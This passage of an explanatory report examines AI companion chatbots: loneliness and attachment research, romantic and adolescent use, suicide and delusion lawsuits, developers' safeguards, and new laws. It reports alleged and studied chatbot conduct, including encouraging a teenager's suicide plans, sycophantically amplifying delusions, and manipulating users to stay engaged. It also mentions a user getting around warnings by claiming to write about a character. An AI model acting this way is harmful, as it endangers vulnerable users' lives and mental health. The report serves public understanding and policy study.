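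The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the 12 studies don't establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, about 90% of the students reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is compatible with attachment, but it doesn't show that the students used the chatbot as a secure base or suffered without it.

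The review is a limited guide to how common attachment or addiction is. It covers work only up to 2025 and includes physical robots and older scripted chatbots as well as current companions. The reviewers had lost the records of their original search, and they don't claim to have found every relevant study. Two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed. Most of the studies also didn't test the strict definitions, so the lack of proof doesn't show that nobody is addicted.

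Some of the longer studies provide indirect evidence about whether users can stop. Of the 439 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached after a year, 108 had stopped using it, which shows that many people can leave. In Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment, 81% of the treatment-group participants who finished went the full two weeks without AI. But intensive Character.AI users were less likely to answer Zhang and colleagues' second survey, and Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Both studies therefore probably missed many of the people most likely to have lost control of their use.

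Kirk and colleagues' participants grew sadder over time about losing a warm chatbot, which is some evidence of separation distress but not of addiction. To test for addiction, researchers would need to ask whether people had repeatedly tried and failed to cut down, and whether their chatbot use had harmed their work or relationships.

The stricter definitions help clinicians avoid treating an ordinary habit as an illness, but they are less useful for deciding whether a product is harmful. In the French and deactivation experiments, people saw less of their friends even without being addicted, and a widower who relies heavily on a chatbot for a few months may be better off with it than without.

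## Romantic use, young people and effects on society

Even a small average effect on loneliness could matter if enough people use chatbots for company. Estimates of how many do so range from under 1% to over 70%, mainly because researchers count different things.

### Counting people and counting messages

Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, surveyed teenagers for *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) and children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). AI companies can also study conversations directly. Zhao and colleagues cite OpenAI's study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, and Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025)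 describes a similar study by Anthropic.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | People who had asked AI for advice | 68% |
| Gallup | People who had used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Teenagers who had ever interacted with an AI companion | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | Young AI users who had ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
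| OpenAI | Messages about relationships or personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic | Conversations for companionship or role-play | 0.5% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with romantic or sexual role-play | under 0.1% |

These figures can all be right. Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot 100 messages a month, and 330 of them each write about their private lives in six messages. About a third of the users have confided in the chatbot, but only 1,980 of the 100,000 messages, or about 2%, are personal.

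The company figures also leave out companion apps, where people may spend far longer. Character.AI's users averaged 93 minutes a day in 2024, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection*. And since Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play, people who want it probably use other chatbots.

Surveys that ask whether someone has "ever" used an AI companion include people who tried one once out of curiosity. In the 2025 survey of teenagers, 52% used a companion at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. In the 2026 survey, 13% of young AI users discussed their feelings with AI at least once a week.

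Figures on romantic use are even less certain. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) says one in five Americans have interacted with AI designed to simulate a romantic partner. Gibbons Institute's *AI Companions* gives the same fraction, but only for young adults and for "simulated companionship" in general. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that one in ten people aged 18 to 24 in the UK say they have had intimate or sexual interactions with an AI companion. None of these figures measures how many people have a lasting relationship with an AI partner.

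### Romantic partners

Most research on these relationships relies on interviews and online forums. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen (2026) interviewed 16 young adults with AI partners and had them keep diaries. They said the relationship made them feel better, eased symptoms of mental illness and taught them social skills. It also raised their expectations of future partners and gave them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well.

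But participants also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit and said the relationship left them less interested in dating people. Four of the 16 suggested that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the AI caused any of these changes.

People may start these relationships for reasons other than lacking a partner. Most of the people interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) began out of curiosity. Nine had several AI partners, and five had a human partner as well. Some hid the AI from their human partner because they expected little understanding. One participant left her AI partner after starting a relationship with a person.

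*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. In 4.1% of the posts, the user had a human partner who knew about the AI. In 0.7%, the user kept the AI secret from their partner, and in 1.1%, the AI had replaced a human relationship. About 71% of posts mentioned no harm, while 9.5% described emotional dependence or addiction.

Harm and secrecy are hard to measure on a forum for enthusiasts, because people who give up their companions may stop posting and people with a secret have a reason not to write about it. *Technically Love* (2026), another analysis of Reddit posts, found mostly ambivalence about AI romance, and only 6% of posts were plainly affectionate. Some users who said their companion had harmed them still hesitated to delete it.

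These are all users' own accounts, so they show little about how human partners feel. They also don't show whether sexual conversations with a chatbot change what people expect from sex with a person. To find out, researchers could follow couples over time and question both partners, ideally starting before one of them begins using a companion.

### Losing a companion

A company can change a companion's personality overnight by altering the model, its filters or its system prompt. When Replika blocked erotic role-play in February 2023, users wrote that partners they had known for months had turned cold. Moderators of the app's Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services.

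OpenAI faced a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Some users said they had lost a friend, and the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

The grief can be intense. One user quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* wrote of a lost companion, "I felt like a good friend had died." Forum posts can't show how common such grief is or how long it lasts, because users who hardly noticed the change had little reason to post. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists "vulnerability to product sunsetting" (a company withdrawing the product) among four potentially harmful traits, but presents its effects as hypotheses.

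Changes meant to protect users can also cause this kind of loss. Replika made its change after the Italian regulator intervened, and some of the warmth that users missed in GPT-4o may have been the sycophancy OpenAI was trying to reduce. Giving users notice and time to say goodbye might soften the loss without forcing a company to keep a harmful feature.

### Adolescents

Many American children use chatbots before they turn 13, the minimum age for the most popular ones. In a survey of 1,211 young people, 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). But only 11% of the teenagers who used them said they enjoyed it "a lot".

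Most children still prefer to confide in people. When Common Sense Media asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports on a survey of 3,800 Europeans aged 11 to 25, in which 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% for friends and 61% for parents.

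The main worry about social development is that teenagers may learn to deal with people by talking to chatbots that always approve of them. A speaker quoted in TechSpot's *AI is the new best friend for many teens* warns that teenagers who are "constantly being validated" won't learn to read social cues or understand another person's perspective. This is plausible, because in experiments sycophantic advice made adults less willing to repair a conflict. But those experiments tested how adults judged particular conflicts and didn't measure how adolescents develop social skills.

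The evidence from young people is mostly about mental health, and is correlational. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17. Those who used AI when in distress reported poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Kayla Anderson, the foundation's head of research, cautioned that the data don't show whether AI use led to poorer mental health or the reverse. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest each may contribute to the other.

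Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. This is weak evidence about companionship, because "AI" included search summaries and homework tools. Age may also explain part of the gap, since older teenagers use AI more than 9-year-olds do and may be lonelier for other reasons.

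To show that chatbots affect social development, researchers would need to follow the same children for years and measure skills such as resolving an argument or making a friend. They would also need to separate companionship from homework use and account for children's other relationships. In the Gallup study, young people who had none of the friendships it examined were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, and limiting chatbot use would not solve that problem.

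### Connected and isolated users

Averages could hide opposite effects on different people. In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue that AI companions will help people who already have friends and harm those who don't. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) explains the reasoning. A person with close friends might rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then have it with the friend. An isolated person is more likely to use the chatbot instead of human company, get less practice with people and gradually lose social skills.

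The paper presents a framework based on existing studies rather than a new experiment. It has a precedent in the work of the psychologist Robert Kraut, whose team reported small increases in loneliness and depression among new internet users in 1998. By 2002 those effects had largely disappeared, but in a second sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for people with more social support and worse outcomes for people with less.

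Common Sense Media's data support part of the argument. Among young AI users, 45% of those who were lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of those who were rarely or never lonely. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot as their first confidant, compared with 3% of those who rarely or never felt lonely.

But the lonelier children were also more likely to use AI to practise conversations or social skills (46% compared with 36%), as were children who found it hard to make friends (47% compared with 37%). The survey doesn't show whether the practice helped them with real people.

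Evidence that isolated users end up worse off is weaker. Stanford University says that Character.AI users with limited offline networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", but the underlying study found only associations. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research, based on two years of Reddit data and interviews, which found that companions can draw users away from important relationships. This finding is closer to the proposed mechanism, but people who discuss their companions on Reddit may not be typical users.

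A randomised trial could test the argument by comparing the effect on isolated and connected people. If each group makes up half the sample, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the average effect overall. The French trial, designed to detect an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, could therefore detect a difference of about 0.12 between the groups.

### The case for companions

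Defenders of companion use also focus on isolated people, but they compare the chatbot with what those people would otherwise have. Fair Observer's *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Amie, But Loneliness Is Real* (2026) suggests that the alternative may be no connection at all. Someone housebound or recently widowed may have no evenings with friends for a chatbot to replace. Psychiatric Times (2026) notes that companions offer people with social anxiety or autism a safe place to practise conversation.

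The possible benefits are also much larger than a few points on a loneliness scale. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said without being asked that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Self-reports can't prove that the app was responsible, but if it helped even a few of them in this way, that benefit could outweigh a slight loss of social contact among many other users. The trials that found average harm don't rule this out, because they did not specifically recruit isolated people who wanted a companion.

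Adults can also reasonably decide for themselves whom or what they talk to in private. This argument is strongest for adults who have few alternatives and know what they are using. It is weaker if the chatbot discourages users from seeking human company, or if the user is a child who has not yet learned what friendship involves.

### Marriage, patience and influence

AI partners could plausibly reduce marriages and births, but there is no population-level evidence that they will. Some of Chen's participants lost interest in dating, while others became more confident about what they wanted from a partner. If 2% of adults of childbearing age had an AI partner, and this stopped a quarter of them from having children they would otherwise have had, births would fall by about 0.5%, too little to distinguish from the effects of other causes.

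Chatbots also can't explain the decline in social contact that began before them. Between 2003 and 2020, the time an average American spent with friends fell from an hour a day to 20 minutes, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. Researchers looking for an effect of AI companions would have to show that the decline had since accelerated, and that the pandemic and other technology did not explain the acceleration.

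Some direct evidence suggests that chatbots weaken people's tolerance for friction with others. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic AI grew less satisfied with their real social interactions. No study has shown that this effect lasts for years or changes how a society behaves. In a survey of American adults who use AI socially, 59% said they would still rather talk to friends or family (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*).

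Companies could also use people's intimate data and trust to influence them. The sale of Character.AI's chats showed that such data exist. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed about 1,058 people in 70 countries and found that 42.8% used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week, and 38% trusted AI to make better decisions for them than government representatives. But only one in four young people in the Autonomy survey trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit", so the 38% figure may partly reflect a low opinion of politicians.

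Uğuz (2026) argues in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* that companies that depend on engagement profit most from emotionally vulnerable users, who are more likely to form intense attachments and disclose intimate information. This is a claim about incentives rather than a measured effect. No study has tested whether a companion could use a long relationship to change how someone votes or spends money.

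## Severe harm, court cases and laws

The most serious harms linked to chatbots are suicides, a killing and episodes of delusion. Most public information about these cases comes from lawsuits, and a complaint gives only the plaintiff's account. Even a transcript that establishes what a chatbot wrote can't show what would have happened if the person had never used it.

### Two deaths and two lawsuits

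Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October, alleging that his death resulted from long and intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the output as protected speech. The parties have since settled, according to Harrison Dupré. No court therefore decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death or made a final ruling on the free-speech defence.

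Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and encouraged his plans. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they contrast this inaction with OpenAI's practice of blocking requests for copyrighted material.

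OpenAI denies responsibility. It says Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, sought information elsewhere and got around warnings by saying he was writing about a character. It also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

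Both accounts of the transcripts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still write something dangerous at another time. The two sides agree that Adam discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but they dispute whether the chatbot helped cause his death.

The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. Strict liability requires the parents to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect was a cause of their son's death, but not that OpenAI was careless. His earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle whether a defect was a cause, because a product can worsen an existing danger.

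The case has not gone to trial. In early 2026, the Superior Court of California (2026) placed it in a coordinated proceeding with similar suits from San Francisco, San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

### The newer cases

Other suits concern delusions. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid beliefs and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate has sued separately over his suicide. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause that case because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve all its issues (Daily Journal, 2026).

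In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, according to his family's lawyers. They allege that months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that ChatGPT caused psychotic episodes from which they are now recovering.

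Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made false promises of safety, especially to parents. They also allege that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged, citing sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

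The states may have less to prove than the families. To show that a company misled consumers, a state generally has to prove that the company's claims were deceptive, not that a chatbot caused a particular death. The states' cases could therefore change how companies advertise their products without settling whether chatbots caused any deaths.

### How a conversation can reinforce a false belief

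Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their neighbours are sending them coded messages. The chatbot agrees that the pattern is striking and suggests what one of the messages might mean. This interpretation seems to the user to come from somebody else, and they offer it as evidence when they next write. The chatbot's replies are based on the whole conversation, so the user's claims and its own earlier agreement both make further agreement more likely.

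The mistake is to count each agreement as independent evidence. Suppose the user starts out 10% sure, which is odds of 1 to 9, and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true belief as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles the odds. After five agreements they are

(1/9) × 2⁵ = 32/9

or about 78%. If the chatbot would have agreed whatever the truth was, its five agreements are worth nothing and the user should still be 10% sure.

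Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated chatbot users who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. Some of these users still became confident of false beliefs. This happened even when the chatbot could state only true facts, because it could choose the facts that suited the user. It also happened when users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The simulation shows that users don't have to be irrational for this to happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens to real people.

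Au Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, tested how eight language models respond to a user who becomes steadily more delusional. Each model went through 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each. On a scale from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (amplifying it), the models averaged about 0.9. In about 40% of the conversations, the model never suggested getting help. The models did worse when the user hinted at a delusion than when they stated it openly. Because the user was a script, the test could not measure changes in anyone's beliefs. Developers have also since replaced those models.

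Evidence from patients is more limited. Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness and found 38 whose use of a chatbot might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. That number is probably too low, since clinicians don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. The study also doesn't establish that chatbots caused the harm. People who are becoming psychotic may seek out a chatbot because their friends have started to disagree with them.

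### From percentages to people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. The head counts below assume 800 million weekly users, slightly fewer than the figure in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

| Sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
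|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates stayed the same, the first row would rise to 630,000 people and each of the others to 1.35 million.

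False alarms could make up much of these totals. For example, if 500 of every million users were in crisis, a detector might find 400 of them and wrongly flag 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. The measured rate would be 0.14%, close to OpenAI's figure, but about 70% of the people flagged would not be in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges this problem. The detector can also miss people, and it can't count anyone who hides their distress.

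Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic in a given week, and some of those who use ChatGPT will write to it about what they are going through. The row on attachment comes closest to measuring an effect of ChatGPT, since nobody can become attached to it without using it, but the row doesn't show whether attached users ended up worse off.

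If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be 12,000 people.

### What developers have changed

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which listed long conversations among the situations where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. It also reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. But on a set of difficult mental health conversations that OpenAI built afterwards, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as intended only 27% of the time.

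An update in October raised that score to 92%. The score rose from 77% to 91% on difficult conversations about suicide, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. OpenAI also moved sensitive conversations to safer models, showed more users crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It estimated that undesired responses in ordinary use fell by 65% for the first two subjects and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

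Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found smaller improvements, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers. They agreed on 71% to 77% of answers, so even experts often differ about what a good reply is. According to an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the automated scores come from language models that apply OpenAI's own policies. A developer that trains a model to follow a policy and then grades it on the same policy should expect high scores.

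Warning signs can also be spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and consults only when there is a serious concern. In tests across separate conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

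All these results describe what ChatGPT writes. None shows that fewer people harmed themselves, or that more people called a helpline or recovered from a delusion. OpenAI could learn more by randomly varying the wording of a crisis message, while still giving every user some form of help, and recording how many open the helpline link.

Measures for minors have the same gap. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents if a teenager seems to be in danger, and it later began to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. Character.AI went furthest by banning under-18s, after first limiting them to two hours a day. The ban removes one source of risk if the age checks work, but teenagers can lie about their age or move to another app. The company has published no evidence on how teenagers fared after the ban.

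### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Its first clause applies only if a system meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
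- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

A second clause bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

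The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator needn't prove that the company intended to distort anyone's behaviour. But the regulator must show both a manipulative technique and its result, which correspond roughly to propensity and efficacy in the experiments. A companion chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye probably doesn't meet the last condition, because an extra minute of chat is not significant harm. A chatbot that frightens somebody into moving their life savings into a worthless fund could meet all four. Sincere sycophancy is a harder case, since it is unclear whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if it arose as a side effect of training on users' ratings.

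The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Developers who sign its safety chapter must evaluate their most capable models for this risk, decide in advance what level is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. They must also report serious incidents, including deaths in which a model was involved. The code is voluntary, lets developers choose much of their method and doesn't require them to publish the full results. Its definition of manipulation doesn't fit a chatbot that harms isolated users one at a time very well, but the incident reports could still cover such harm.

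### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law has been in force since November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services. They must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not talking to a human, though this notice is required no more than once a day, and repeat it every three hours in a long interaction. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

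California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, namely meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. That could cover a general assistant as well as Replika, although the law exempts customer service bots and some others. Its main duties are these:

- The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.
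- It must have a protocol against producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish the details and refer users at risk to a crisis service.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
- From July 2027, it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

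People who suffer an injury because of a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law leaves enforcement to the state.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The draft requires providers to watch for signs of extreme emotion and dependence, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user says they intend to die by suicide. Providers must remind users to pause after two hours, and minors need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. Services with over a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must undergo a safety assessment. The draft also bars companion chatbots from obstructing users who want to leave, which would prohibit the clingiest farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' tests.

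In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age.

| Rule | What users are told | What companies measure or report |
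|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Nothing | No routine reports |
| EU code of practice | Nothing | Evaluations of manipulation and serious incidents, to the AI Office |
| New York | That the chatbot isn't human | No routine reports |
| California SB 243 | The same if they could be misled, plus break reminders for minors | Crisis referrals, yearly from 2027 |
| China, 2025 draft | That the chatbot is AI, plus break reminders | Users' dependence and a safety assessment |

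None of these rules requires a company to find out whether its product makes users lonelier or more distressed. California's count of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a rise could reflect more people in distress, better detection or more false alarms. Publishing the number of active users and the detector's error rates alongside the count would help.

There is also little evidence that reminding users a chatbot isn't human helps. Most companion users already know this, and simple labels did little to weaken a chatbot's influence in the experiments on sycophantic advice and shopping. Detailed warnings about tactics and motives worked better, but none of the American laws requires them.

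### Objections to the laws

Some critics regard restrictions on what a chatbot may write as censorship. Adults have a right to read about suicide, argue about religion or play out a romance, and a company that fears lawsuits may block all three. Judge Conway's decision did not settle whether such restrictions are censorship. The objection is stronger against bans on content than against New York's notices, because US courts usually accept short factual disclosures more readily, and it is weakest against a rule that chatbots must let people end a conversation.

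Age checks burden adults as well as minors. Suppose a program estimates the ages of 100 million adults and wrongly classes 5% of them as minors. Five million adults must then upload an identity document or accept a chatbot made for teenagers. Hackers can steal these documents, which could also link a person's legal name to their private conversations. The company may one day put those conversations up for sale, as Character.AI did. Checks that confirm somebody is over 18 without revealing who they are would reduce these risks.

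Restrictions can also take support away from people who have little of it. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, partly because he feared it would lead to a total ban on minors using such chatbots. A teenager who can't talk to a companion chatbot may talk to a parent instead, to nobody, or to an openly available model with no safeguards. Researchers could use Character.AI's ban to find out which is most common. Its 17-year-old users lost their chats in November 2025 while its 18-year-olds kept them, so researchers could compare how the two groups' loneliness and contact with friends changed over the following months.
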